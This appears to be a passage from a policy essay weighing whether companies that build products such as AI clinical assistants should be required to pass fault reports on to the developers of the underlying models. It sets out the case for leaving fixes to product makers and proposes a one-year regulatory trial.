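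Reports about open models would therefore need to reach more people. The developer could publish a warning and correct the next version. Websites that host the weights could put the warning on the download page and notify users who signed up for alerts. The California report suggests that these hosts should publish figures on how widely each model is used, which would help a regulator judge how urgent the warning is. But each product maker would still have to correct its own copy, and some would never see the warning. The sector regulator's power over the product matters most in these cases, because the regulator may be the only authority that can order a repair.

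### The case for leaving it to product makers

There is a serious argument against building any system for passing reports on to developers. A product maker can add a dose calculator that catches a tripled dose, whether the error comes from the current model, next year's model or a typing mistake. This may protect patients better than retraining the model. Developers also replace their models so often that a report may concern a version few people still use. The maker can switch suppliers or claim compensation under its contract, which gives the developer a commercial reason to improve.

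This approach is also easier for governments to enforce. According to Schwab and colleagues, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that countries without a frontier developer should focus on how companies deploy AI, because they have little hope of controlling the companies that build it. The study of 20 jurisdictions partly supports Leicht. Sector-specific rules are quicker and easier to enforce because the regulator already has a relationship with the firm, but they rarely reach the developer. A health regulator in a small country can quickly order an AI clinical assistant off the market, but might wait months for an answer from a developer overseas.

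A duty to notify the developer might also tempt a company to send the notice and leave a dangerous product on sale while it waits for a new model. The company should have to deal with the problem in its own product even after notifying the developer, as manufacturers must under the Cyber Resilience Act.

The argument is weakest when many products share a fault. Suppose 20 clinical assistants misread the same kind of dosing table, and each maker adds a safeguard only after its own product has injured a child. If the makers keep their reports to themselves, 20 children are injured, compared with two if the first two reports reach the developer and it warns the other 18 makers in time. The real benefit would be smaller, because warnings take time and some makers would ignore them.

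Nobody knows how often such faults occur, and it will be hard to find out while each report stops at the product maker. Wei and Heim did not fully compare costs and benefits, and they acknowledge that other policies might achieve the same goals better. A trial could provide some evidence at modest cost. For a year, a regulator could require the makers of clinical assistants to notify their model developers of serious injuries, then count how many notices led to a correction or a warning to other customers. If almost none did, the case for leaving the matter to product makers would be much stronger.
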